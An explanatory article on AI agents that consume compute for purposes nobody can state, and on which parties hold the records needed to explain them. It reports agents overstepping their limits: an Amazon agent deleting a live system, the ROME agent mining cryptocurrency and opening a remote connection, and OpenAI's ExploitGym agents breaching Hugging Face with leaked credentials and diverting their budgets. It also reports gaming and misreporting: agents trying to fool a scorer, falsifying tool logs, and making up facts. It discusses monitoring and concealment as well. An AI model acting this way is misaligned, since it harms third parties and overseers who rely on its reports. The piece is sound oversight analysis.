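# AI systems that take resources for undisclosed purposes, and human control over infrastructure

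## AI agents and the resources they run on

AI agents are AI models that take actions through tools, such as running code or spending money, over many steps. They use chips, electricity and accounts that belong to people and organisations, and the owners usually know what these resources are being used for, but not always. For example, an engineer in charge of a computing cluster (a group of networked machines that share work) might find on Monday that forty processors are running at full capacity. The job is running under the valid account of a researcher who told an agent on Friday to speed up a piece of software and then went home. She never mentioned using forty processors. The bill and the electricity meter correctly record how much the job has used, but nobody in the building knows what the machines are computing.

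Most of the possible explanations are mundane. The agent may be running a long series of tests for good reason, or it may be stuck in a loop. Someone may have stolen the researcher's password. Training may also have left the agent with a tendency to acquire machines whether or not the task needs them, or the agent may be working on something nobody assigned it. All of these look alike on the usage page. How well the engineer can tell them apart depends on how agents act, whose authority they act under, and which company holds which records.

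### How an agent acts

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an agent as a general-purpose model that developers have connected to tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface, so that it can pursue a goal a user states in ordinary language. The model only produces text. Software around it, called scaffolding, gives it a task description and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or open a web page. The scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or something stops it.

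An agent's tools can be as narrow as a search box or much broader. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, describes agents that read screenshots of a whole desktop, move the cursor and type, which lets them use any program a person could operate on that machine. The study also recounts a trial, run by Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and others, in which an agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. Without being asked, the agent reorganised its work partway through and cut its running costs by a factor of ten. It also made up a phone number instead of asking for the real one, and the researchers found out only when they read the logs afterwards.

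Such logs can include a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working out what to do. They also include telemetry, the automatic records of what machines, networks and accounts are doing, such as which command ran, when, and under whose name. A reasoning trace may state a purpose, but it was written by the model whose conduct is in doubt, and the statement may be incomplete or wrong. Telemetry is better evidence of events but does not record their purpose. For example, an entry showing that forty processors started at 02:14 is very strong evidence that they started, but it does not show why.

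Neither record shows whether the agent was allowed to start them. That depends on permissions, which are stored rules about what each account may do, and an agent commonly acts through the account of the person who launched it. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can run in a terminal (a window for typing commands) with direct access to the user's files and development tools. An agent running this way can usually read, delete, launch or buy whatever the user can from there, unless someone has set narrower limits or required a person's approval. The researcher on the cluster may hold the right to two hundred processors because she once needed them for a deadline, and the cluster checks only whether her account has that right, not what the processors are used for.

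According to Bollinger and colleagues, a company can limit the agents it runs in its own cloud environment by using accounts with restricted roles, isolated environments for running code, approval steps and caps on the rate of activity. Each of these controls makes the agent less useful for some tasks, so companies have a continuing reason to loosen them. An agent with broad legitimate access can also do damage without gaining any further access. In December 2025, according to the same study, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt a live system while working on a routine bug fix, causing a 13-hour outage.

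### What training rewards

An agent can come to start extra machines without any instruction to do so, through reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model so that whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. In the simplest version, the adjustment after one attempt is

Δθ = α (R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

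where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, aₜ for the action at step t, sₜ for the situation at that step, and π for the probability the model gave to that action. R is the score of the whole attempt, b is the average score across attempts, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The sum runs over every step, and every step gets the same multiplier, R − b. Suppose an agent starts a second machine in 8 attempts out of 100, and those attempts score 0.7 on average while the rest score 0.5. The overall average is 0.516, so the attempts with a second machine carry an average multiplier of +0.184, and training makes the actions in them more likely, the second machine included. Nobody wrote a rule in favour of extra machines, and the scoring program need not have measured them.

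Coincidences tend to cancel out over many thousands of attempts, so a habit that survives training has usually had some real connection with the score, though that connection may have held only in training. If using extra machines didn't lower the score there, nothing discouraged the agent from starting more than it needed. Developers can discourage this habit by subtracting a penalty for compute from the score, provided they think to do so and the penalty covers the resource in question.

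### What an agent can use and exchange

Compute means processing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres, and the time someone spends using it. Agents cannot run without it, since every step of the loop uses some. They also always use electricity, though indirectly, and may use storage, money, industrial equipment such as machine tools or laboratory robots, and credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open accounts).

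Most of these resources can be converted into one another. An agent with money can rent chips by the hour, and it can use chips to earn money by doing paid work or mining cryptocurrency. A credential may be worth more than either, because its holder can run up costs on somebody else's account. Storage lets an agent keep notes, files or results for use after a session ends. The amount of computing that electricity can power depends on the chips. Industrial equipment is the hardest to convert, because an agent must either operate it through software or pay a firm that owns it, and the work then goes only as fast as the machinery. Conversion generally takes longer the more it depends on physical work. Renting a machine takes minutes, while the largest data centres take a little under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to *AI data centers*, a catalogue by Epoch AI, a research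 institute that tracks AI hardware.

An AI agent running for an unexplained purpose might add little to a company's bill. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could generate upwards of 5 million tokens a day, at a cost of around $75. (Tokens are the word fragments by which model providers charge.) The real bill would be higher, because providers also charge for the text an agent reads. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's daily use of agents at that company at $2,400 in October, at the prices customers pay, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. One more agent at $75 would add about 3% to the median researcher's total and about 0.3% to the heavy user's. Because the median had also risen 62% since September, somebody watching only the totals would have almost no chance of noticing the extra agent.

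OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These choices were hypothetical, but they give a rough measure of how much the researchers value agents relative to compute and colleagues. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing the company's stock-market filing, that Anthropic's own use of its Claude models, again valued at customer prices, first exceeded its monthly spending on personnel in April 2026, excluding pay in shares. List prices probably overstate what this use costs Anthropic. Even so, an organisation that spent this much on staff would normally know what each employee was there to do, which is a reason to expect similar knowledge of what its AI use is for.

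### From the power line to the task

Several parties are involved in powering a computing task, and they know very different amounts about it. The power supplier meters the site, so it can see that demand rose at two in the morning but not which job caused the rise. The site's operator can usually track power and temperature by room or by rack, which helps show where a job is running but gives little information about what it is doing.

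The owner of the hardware knows which chips are installed, which have failed and who has leased them, but may not run the building. Epoch AI's definition of an AI data centre requires a shared hardware owner or facility operator, and its table of record-holding sites lists owners and users separately. For Colossus 1, one of the largest sites of 2024 and 2025, the table lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user. A cloud provider rents machines, which it may also own, to many customers. It has each customer's name, payment details, hours of use and volume of network traffic, but it does not normally inspect what customers compute, partly because they pay for that privacy.

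The customer is the first party with a real claim to know the purpose. Inside the customer's organisation there are project names, budgets, telemetry from the jobs and, somewhere, the instruction that a person typed. But the agent's reasoning often happens elsewhere, on the machines of the company that provides the model, and so the records split. Bollinger and colleagues work through the main arrangements:

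| Arrangement | Who holds the detailed records | What others can see |
|---|---|---|
| A company runs an agent in its own cloud environment | The company has the records of tool use; the model provider logs each request for reasoning | Outsiders see almost nothing; some providers let business customers switch off the logging of inputs and outputs |
| An agent comes inside a software product | The vendor | The customer gets a filtered view of its own activity; only the vendor can compare customers |
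| Actions happen on the user's machine, reasoning at the provider (Claude Code, for example) | The user's side has the files, commands and screenshots; the provider has the reasoning requests | Someone watching the network can see connections to the provider |
| A downloaded model runs on the operator's own hardware | The operator alone | Close to nothing |

No single party in these arrangements automatically knows both how much power is being used and why. The people closest to the power supply know the most about how much is used, but the purpose is best known to those close to whoever gave the instruction. To connect the two, somebody has to match a meter reading to a rack, the rack to a rental, the rental to a job and the job to a request. Different companies often hold these records, and they keep them mainly for billing. The engineer with the forty busy processors has a comparatively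 easy task, since the cluster and the researcher belong to the same organisation.

Even there, accounts of purpose tend to be coarse. In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. To get that figure, the company counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. This two-way split is useful to the public, but it would not tell the engineer what a particular job was for.

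### The scale in 2026

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average draw of about 55 gigawatts. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects their use to roughly double to 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of world demand, according to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In 2025, demand from data centres rose 17% while world electricity demand rose 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Demand from AI-focused centres rose 50%, according to Jones (2026) in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. The IEA names AI agents among the energy-intensive uses that are pushing consumption up even as each task uses less energy.

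Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site by power capacity in November 2026 was Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Power is an imperfect measure of computing capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee first by computing capacity.

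These figures are estimates from sources such as satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI says that about 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that gives a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts, a margin of error larger than the capacity of most data centres. The figures also describe how much power a site could draw, not how much it is drawing, and many users may share one site. Forty processors would need some tens of kilowatts, less than a ten-thousandth of New Carlisle's capacity, so an observer outside the site could not detect them from power use alone.

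The number of agents is harder to find because only the companies that run them can count them. The figures here all come from Anthropic, which reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on its main internal platform, according to Soni. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect. It made more than a billion decisions that month, roughly one every 80 seconds for each running agent, and blocked about one action in 47,000, or some 21,000 in total. *AI's role in building AI surging?*, in the Indian newspaper Mint, reported that a second automated system reviewed activity afterward and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a human.

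People could not read much more of what their agents produce than they already do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. For non-technical staff alone, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week.

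## What counts as taking resources without a disclosed purpose

The engineer with forty busy processors needs to know whether someone with the right to permit this use did so, and whether the people responsible for the agent can say what the use is for. An AI agent takes resources for an undisclosed purpose when those people cannot state the purpose from the evidence they have, even if nobody is hiding it. Whether they can state the purpose does not determine whether the use was permitted.

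### Permission and explanation

The researcher's account can start two hundred processors, but a use is authorised only if someone entitled to approve it has approved the use actually made. If the head of her laboratory allowed forty processors for a particular set of tests, a job that does anything else is unauthorised, and an engineer who cannot tell what the job does cannot tell whether it is authorised. The head might instead save everyone time with a broader permission, letting researchers use their allowance for anything connected with their projects. The same job could then be authorised even though nobody can describe what it does.

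The people responsible are whoever launched the agent, the organisation that runs it and, for some questions, the company that trained the model. Only one of them needs to be able to explain the use, but the explanation must be based on evidence. For example, "It's probably running tests" is a guess until somebody checks the job's records.

An explanation can also be too vague. Drawing on earlier research, Christian List (2025) notes in *Can AI systems have free will?* that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The engineer wants to know why the agent is using forty processors instead of four, and why it is still using them on Monday. "To make the software faster" answers neither question, but "to test forty versions side by side, a thousand runs each" answers both, and she can check it.

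| | Those responsible can state the purpose | They cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | An agent uses forty processors for tests the researcher asked for | An agent uses forty processors within the researcher's allowance, and nobody knows what they are computing |
| Not authorised | An agent borrows another team's idle machines to finish the tests sooner, and its logs show this | An agent opens a cloud account nobody approved and runs programs there that nobody can identify |

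The authorised but unexplained case is the easiest to overlook. Unauthorised use tends to cause events that people notice, such as a blocked request or an invoice from an unfamiliar company. Authorised use stays within its limits, so it causes no such event. People also tend to treat approval as an explanation. The manager who approved the budget assumes the researcher knows what the machines are doing, and the researcher assumes anything within the budget is fine.

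A use of resources can also become unexplained even if the agent does not change. Bollinger and colleagues found that once agents prove useful, their operators review the output less critically and lose track of what the agents have done over time. They give priority to legitimately deployed agents that then exceed their intended parameters. Current systems are already capable of this, whereas escaping and gathering resources independently would require capabilities they lack.

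### Acquisition, diversion, waste and damage

An unexplained bill may reflect quite different events. Suppose a firm gives an agent $500 and two rented machines to build a sales forecast.

The agent spends $900 on the forecast, $400 more than anyone authorised. Everyone knows what the money was for, and none of it was diverted, meaning put to a use other than the task it was granted for. Whether the agent acquired resources depends on where the extra $400 came from. If the firm's payment card already allowed $2,000 and the $500 limit was only an instruction, the agent disobeyed the instruction but gained nothing new. If it got the card's limit raised, it acquired money it did not have before. If it had instead spent exactly $500 but used $200 of that to buy data for an unrelated project, that would be diversion, even though the total was within the limit.

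If the agent rents six more machines, it has acquired them. If the firm told it to rent whatever it needed, nothing is wrong with the acquisition itself, but whether the agent uses the machines properly is a separate question.

If the forecast is ready on Tuesday and the machines keep running until the end of the month, they are being wasted. Waste is an explanation to consider early, because agents waste resources so easily. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes tests in which researchers tried to make agents misbehave. In one, an agent called Ash handed a task to two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen if the user wanted the same for ten files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources among the problems, but it left both programs running.

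The fault often lies in the software around the model. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit, and confirmed 68 such failures in 47 projects. In one of them, the program keeps calling the model as long as it requests another web search, and each time adds the latest exchange to the model's input. If every round adds k tokens, the model has read k·n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total after n rounds. At 1,000 tokens a round, a single request that runs for a thousand rounds uses about 500 million tokens. Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed failure, but the scan could find only loops that are visible in the code, and it did not measure how often they fail to stop in practice.

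Lastly, the agent might delete the firm's live sales system while tidying up. This is damage, because the firm has lost something even if the agent has gained nothing. Damage can have a known purpose. For example, the coding agent behind Amazon's 13-hour outage was fixing a bug, and according to Bollinger and colleagues, it chose deletion as the most efficient solution.

### Why nobody can say what the use is for

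There are at least five reasons why the people responsible might be unable to state a purpose, and each calls for a different remedy. The list is a working division for this subject, not an established classification, and is ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

The purpose may have been recorded but never read. The researcher's instruction, the agent's reasoning trace and the job's output may all be in storage. The remedy is to read them, or to label every job with a link to a request. Neither requires a scientific advance, but both take people's time. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that agents at OpenAI communicated and collaborated in 2026 without any human noticing; the company later published excerpts from the transcripts.

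A person may be concealing the purpose. The researcher could be using the agent to mine cryptocurrency while telling her colleagues that it is testing software. The remedy is then an ordinary investigation, with interviews and an audit of her account, or a legal demand for records if a company is keeping quiet about what it runs in a data centre. Bollinger and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their study because the AI system is only a tool in such cases, but the engineer still has to consider it because she does not yet know which kind of case she has. People can also be an unseen cause without meaning to hide. In one incident in *Agents of Chaos*, two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation until it turned out that a user was stepping in every few messages to keep it going.

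An AI system may start extra machines out of a trained habit, whether or not they help, and have no further purpose. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) describes another habit that some models acquire by accident, cheating to win. Looking for a motive behind such a habit can badly mislead people. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes a chimpanzee named Nim, whose trainers hoped he was learning sign language. His longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeatedly demanded an orange. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of the sessions, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, and he asked whether such animals had simply learned that frantic signing brought food sooner. The remedy for a habit is to retrain the model, for example with a penalty for using compute, or to cap what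 it can use.

Another possibility is that the system has a purpose, but only as a pattern in the model's numbers that nobody can read. Reading it would require better tools for examining models from the inside, and it is unclear how much such tools could reveal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's raw numbers which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. However, the networks were very simple, and the test did not look at their activity while they worked. List cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark that found individual neurons in language models that reliably track places and dates. Some of what a model represents is therefore readable, but knowing that it represents a place or date is still far from knowing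 its purpose.

The hardest claim to establish is that the system itself is concealing its purpose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares the problem with reading an animal's behaviour. People know roughly what a dog wants, so they can work out what it believes from what it does. With a language model, they are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two fit the same action. Summerfield and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers gave models a question with a hint about the answer. The models frequently switched to the hinted answer, but their reasoning traces mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases. Some researchers took this as a sign of deception, but a trace that was incomplete for other reasons would look the same.

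An agent that behaves well may still be concealing something. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a system with unwanted aims may behave helpfully because that serves those aims. Investigators therefore need records that the agent cannot write or edit, and experiments in which concealment and error would lead to different results. For instance, an agent that hides its use of machines should leave out more when it has reason to think someone will read its report, while a careless agent should make about the same mistakes whether or not it expects a reader.

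### Does an AI system have purposes at all?

Two of these explanations, the unreadable purpose and the concealed one, hold only if an AI system can have a purpose of its own. The best-known defence of talking this way is *True Believers*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981). People can predict what an object will do from its physical makeup, or from what it was designed to do, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. When both methods are impractical, they can take what Dennett calls the intentional stance. They treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, a chess computer's opponent can predict that it won't take a knight if that would lose it a rook, without knowing anything about its circuits.

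Accounts differ on what taking this stance commits someone to believing about the system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what the system really is. Dennett himself went further and held that anything whose behavior the strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the fullest sense. List treats successful explanations that appeal to goals as evidence that a system really is an agent, much as successful explanations that appeal to gravity are evidence that gravity exists.

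The engineer can use the stance to make testable predictions about the agent on the cluster. If the agent is trying to make the software faster, it should release the processors when further testing stops helping. If it is trying to keep the machines, it should find other work to run on them.

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls such talk misleading. He was responding to reports about a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into servers at Hugging Face, another AI company. An agent, he argues, is a fairly simple program that calls a language model in a loop. After thousands of unchecked rounds, the result is likely to be a garbled version of what people wanted, not the product of a plot. Newport gives little weight to reasoning traces that sound like plotting, because models sometimes produce plausible reasoning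 unrelated to how they reached an answer, and they were trained on many stories about rebellious machines. He blames the companies that run such loops unsupervised. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* adds that the "1,200 agents" were one model run 1,200 times, and that talk of machine minds distracts from human decisions such as switching off the safeguards.

Newport describes the loop correctly, but the description doesn't settle the matter. As List points out, a computer is also electricity flowing through chips, and no software engineer could work with only that description. Even the very plain definition of an agent given by Willison (2025), a programmer, includes a goal, "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Newport's earlier essay, *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?*, described a "rational" plan to achieve "the provided goal". He can say this consistently because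 that goal was the testers' own. But the testers did not provide the intermediate goal of getting into Hugging Face's servers, and an account of the incident needs some way to describe that goal.

A reader's comment under Newport's later essay makes the best case for goal talk. The reader suggests that the agents would not have done many of the things they did if they had not "believed" that the scoring program would check how they reached their answers. Researchers could test this by changing what the program checks. If the agents' behaviour changed with it, goal talk would have let researchers predict something that they could not predict from the bare description of the loop.

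The stance is also very easy to take, which supports Newport's view. Dennett applies it even to thermostats and lightning, so the fact that a goal fits a system's behaviour is weak evidence by itself that the system has that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the same behaviour usually fits many goals. A mouse heading for cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese or just something yellow. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they propose watching how agents behave in realistic simulations without attributing intentions to them.

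### What remains if Newport is right

If agents have no purposes of their own, whether they had permission still depends on what people allowed and what the machines did. An engineer can still establish whether an agent acquired, diverted or damaged resources by comparing what it had, what its owners granted those resources for and what is left. She can also identify waste if she judges it by the purpose of the person who set the task.

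The engineer would ask which instruction, habit or fault led the agent to use forty processors, and what would end that use, rather than what the agent wants them for. "Training rewarded parallel attempts, and nobody set a limit" would be a complete answer, and it would still explain why the agent used forty processors instead of four.

If the system has no purpose, unread records, secretive people and trained habits could still explain its resource use, and the remedies would be the same. Engineers would be looking for an unreadable cause rather than an unreadable purpose, but they would need the same tools. Concealment by the system is the explanation that changes most, because a system with no purpose has none to hide. Its reports can still disagree with the telemetry, as when it reports using four processors and the cluster has recorded forty. An engineer can measure that mismatch without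 a theory of the system's goals, and the mismatch is reason enough to stop relying on the reports.

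## Recorded cases and what was learned about their purpose

An engineer who finds that an agent's reports disagree with the telemetry knows that something is wrong, but not what the agent was doing. How much more she can learn depends on which records exist and who may read them. In one case of agents taking resources, outsiders have only a few paragraphs written by the team involved. In another, outside investigators read the agents' messages and reasoning traces.

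### ROME and the mining traffic

In 2025 a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training ROME, an agent meant mainly for programming, when the firewall of Alibaba's cloud business flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. According to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach machines on the internal network. Some resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers compete for coins by solving numerical puzzles.

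The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured network rule or an intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own telemetry and training records, it found that the strange traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes (single attempts at a task) in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model's logs, the team found the agent starting the tool calls and programs that led to the traffic.

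The team reports two especially serious acts. In one instance, the agent opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba machine to an outside address. It also diverted chips from training to cryptocurrency mining. According to the team, the task prompts did not ask for either act, and the tasks did not require them.

The account omits most of what an outsider would need to judge it. The team does not say how many chips were mining, for how long, at what cost or in how many episodes. It does not describe the tasks, quote a reasoning trace or say where the coins would have gone, so nobody outside can tell whether the agent acquired any money. The team analysed its logs statistically, but it reports categories of unsafe behaviour without counts. It comes closest to describing a motive with the phrase "instrumental side effects", which is ambiguous because an instrumental act serves some further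 end and a side effect does not.

Some journalists supplied a motive. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Hijacks Cloud GPUs for Secret Crypto Mining* said that the agent had figured out that more computing power meant better performance. This is backwards, because mining uses computing power and produces money. Crypto News Australia's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* said that ROME had apparently determined that extra compute and money would help it finish its tasks. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. The team's account contains no reasoning by the agent that supports any of these explanations. Neither the team nor Alibaba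 immediately responded to Axios' request for comment for *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

### Rival explanations for the mining

If the agent was mining as a step towards its task, it would have had to earn coins, exchange them and spend the money on something useful before the episode ended. The team mentions elsewhere that the stage of training in which agents attempt tasks may last hundreds of seconds, which leaves very little time for this. A task that involved testing mining software would be an exception, but the team's statement that the tasks did not need mining seems to rule that out.

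The mining could have been a habit reinforced in training, which requires less of the agent. If mining happened to occur in attempts that scored well for other reasons, training could have made it more common. It should then have become more frequent as training went on. The team saw no clear pattern in time, which is mild evidence against this explanation, but they may have meant only that the alerts came at irregular hours. Rare mining may not need reinforcement to explain it, since a model that has read a lot of code and tries many commands will sometimes try strange ones.

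The timing makes an intruder with separate access unlikely, because such an intruder would have little reason to mine cryptocurrency only while an agent was running code. The team's first suspicion of an intruder was still reasonable, since criminals had attacked Alibaba's rented cloud machines before to mine on them. ITPro's *Alibaba ECS instances targeted in new cryptojacking campaign* reported those attacks, drawing on research by the security firm Trend Micro.

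The timing is also consistent with a program or instruction planted in the material the agent worked on. The team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 software repositories. If the agent installed a package from one of them that contained a hidden miner, the logs would show the agent starting the tool call that led to the mining, which is what the team describes. heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reported that the paper rules out a planted instruction, but the team claims only that no prompt requesting mining or remote access triggered the events. A file the agent opened while working is not a prompt in that sense, and the team later used malicious files and vulnerable dependencies in its own safety tests.

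An employee could also have hidden a miner in the software that runs whenever an agent does. No published evidence implicates anyone, and the team would have had to miss the code or conceal it. But unlike an outside intruder, an employee could have timed the mining to coincide with the agent's work.

The last possibility is that the agent was not ROME. The account appears in a section on preparing training data and begins with the collection of recorded attempts at tasks. Elsewhere the team explains that other models, including Anthropic's Claude and a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, produced many such recordings for ROME to learn from. When describing the mining, the team writes "the agent" and never "ROME". But it also refers to reinforcement-learning records and says the behaviour arose during reinforcement learning, which suggests a model in training. If one of the other models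 was responsible, ROME's training cannot explain the mining, and developers would need to look for the same behaviour in a model that many more people use.

Different records would support each explanation:

| Explanation | What the records should contain |
|---|---|
| A step towards the task | Reasoning that connects mining to the task, or an attempt to spend the proceeds |
| A habit reinforced in training | More mining later in training, and above-average scores in the episodes that included it |
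| An intruder | Access from outside, and mining that continues when no agent is running |
| A planted program or instruction | The same mining when a person or another model opens the same files |
| A member of staff | Mining code or a payout account that belongs to an employee |
| A different model | That model's name in the logs of the episodes concerned |

The address receiving the coins would probably be the easiest evidence to check, because mining software normally needs one. If the agent created a new account for the money, the logs should show it. An address copied from an online tutorial would suggest that the agent was imitating the tutorial, since the money would go to a stranger. If the address was known from earlier attacks, that would suggest that criminals were involved.

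The team's account includes none of this evidence. The alerts matched the episodes, which is good reason to believe that code run by an agent caused the traffic, and makes a separate intruder unlikely. The episodes were short, which counts against the traffic being a deliberate step towards the task. The published facts are not enough to tell whether the explanation is a habit, planted material, an insider or another model. Someone with the logs might be able to settle the question quickly.

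### How the Hugging Face breach happened

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what its models could do. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and from other agents. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, so many agents had an impossible task.

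Two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

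The message board began as a shared service that supplied the agents with software packages. An agent that had concluded its task was impossible discovered that it could leave notes there and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents posted more than a thousand messages. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything.

The agents could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and came to believe that a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents spent the following days trying to discover how this imagined scorer worked and how to fool it. One agent with an unusually large budget sent hundreds of assignments to the others.

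On July 10, an agent found valid Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day, the agents got into the company's systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents also used other companies' systems. They took over a customer's sandbox at Modal, a company that rents computing by the hour, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own platform was not compromised. They stored files, credentials and attack programs in someone's account at a firm that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and they relayed requests through public web services. The agents also diverted part of the computing budget OpenAI had given them for their tasks. OpenAI withheld the size of those budgets, so the amount diverted is not public.

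### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Early reports said that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that they wanted material in Hugging Face's datasets that would let them pass, and The Decoder reported that they had broken in to steal solutions. What they took fits this explanation. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar test.

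Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents seemed to be attacking Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to obtain answers. The agents could already calculate their flags, so a stolen answer key would have added little. Many were also confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The agents' messages and reasoning traces indicate that they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer judged them.

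One coordinating agent had a more ambitious plan, which was to replace a target program with an easier one. It assigned other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the machines running the targets, which would have made the replacement possible. They found none, and the coordinating agent seemed to abandon the attack. An agent with this purpose would be expected to stop at that point, but the transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

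OpenAI's own report is closer to the early accounts. It says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. The two versions are partly compatible, since a dataset of earlier attempts could contain both solutions and clues about scoring. But investigators could not have told from a list of stolen files which of these the agents mainly wanted. They needed to know what the agents already had and what the agents believed about the scorer.

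The agents acted partly to help one another, not only to pass a test. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they believed it would help the shared research and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. One agent with a large remaining budget gave in after others urged it to end its run for such an experiment. Its reasoning trace reads, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

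### How far to trust the finding

The agents had been trying to falsify their records, so any conclusion drawn from those records is open to doubt. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, around 7% of the total, in which the log of a tool call was partly false. All the examples they found were small tests, but they could not rule out more skilful tampering, which would be harder to detect.

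The reasoning traces are more credible than the action logs in one respect. The agents tried to deceive an automated scorer but, oddly, made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. The traces are therefore full of open plans to cheat, which an agent writing its reasoning to look innocent would have left out. This is good evidence that the agents meant to cheat, though it does not prove that every stated reason was the real cause of an action.

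A more serious weakness is that the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and the work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators found that the reading agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, a reading agent failed to make clear that another agent had written an innocent-looking description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

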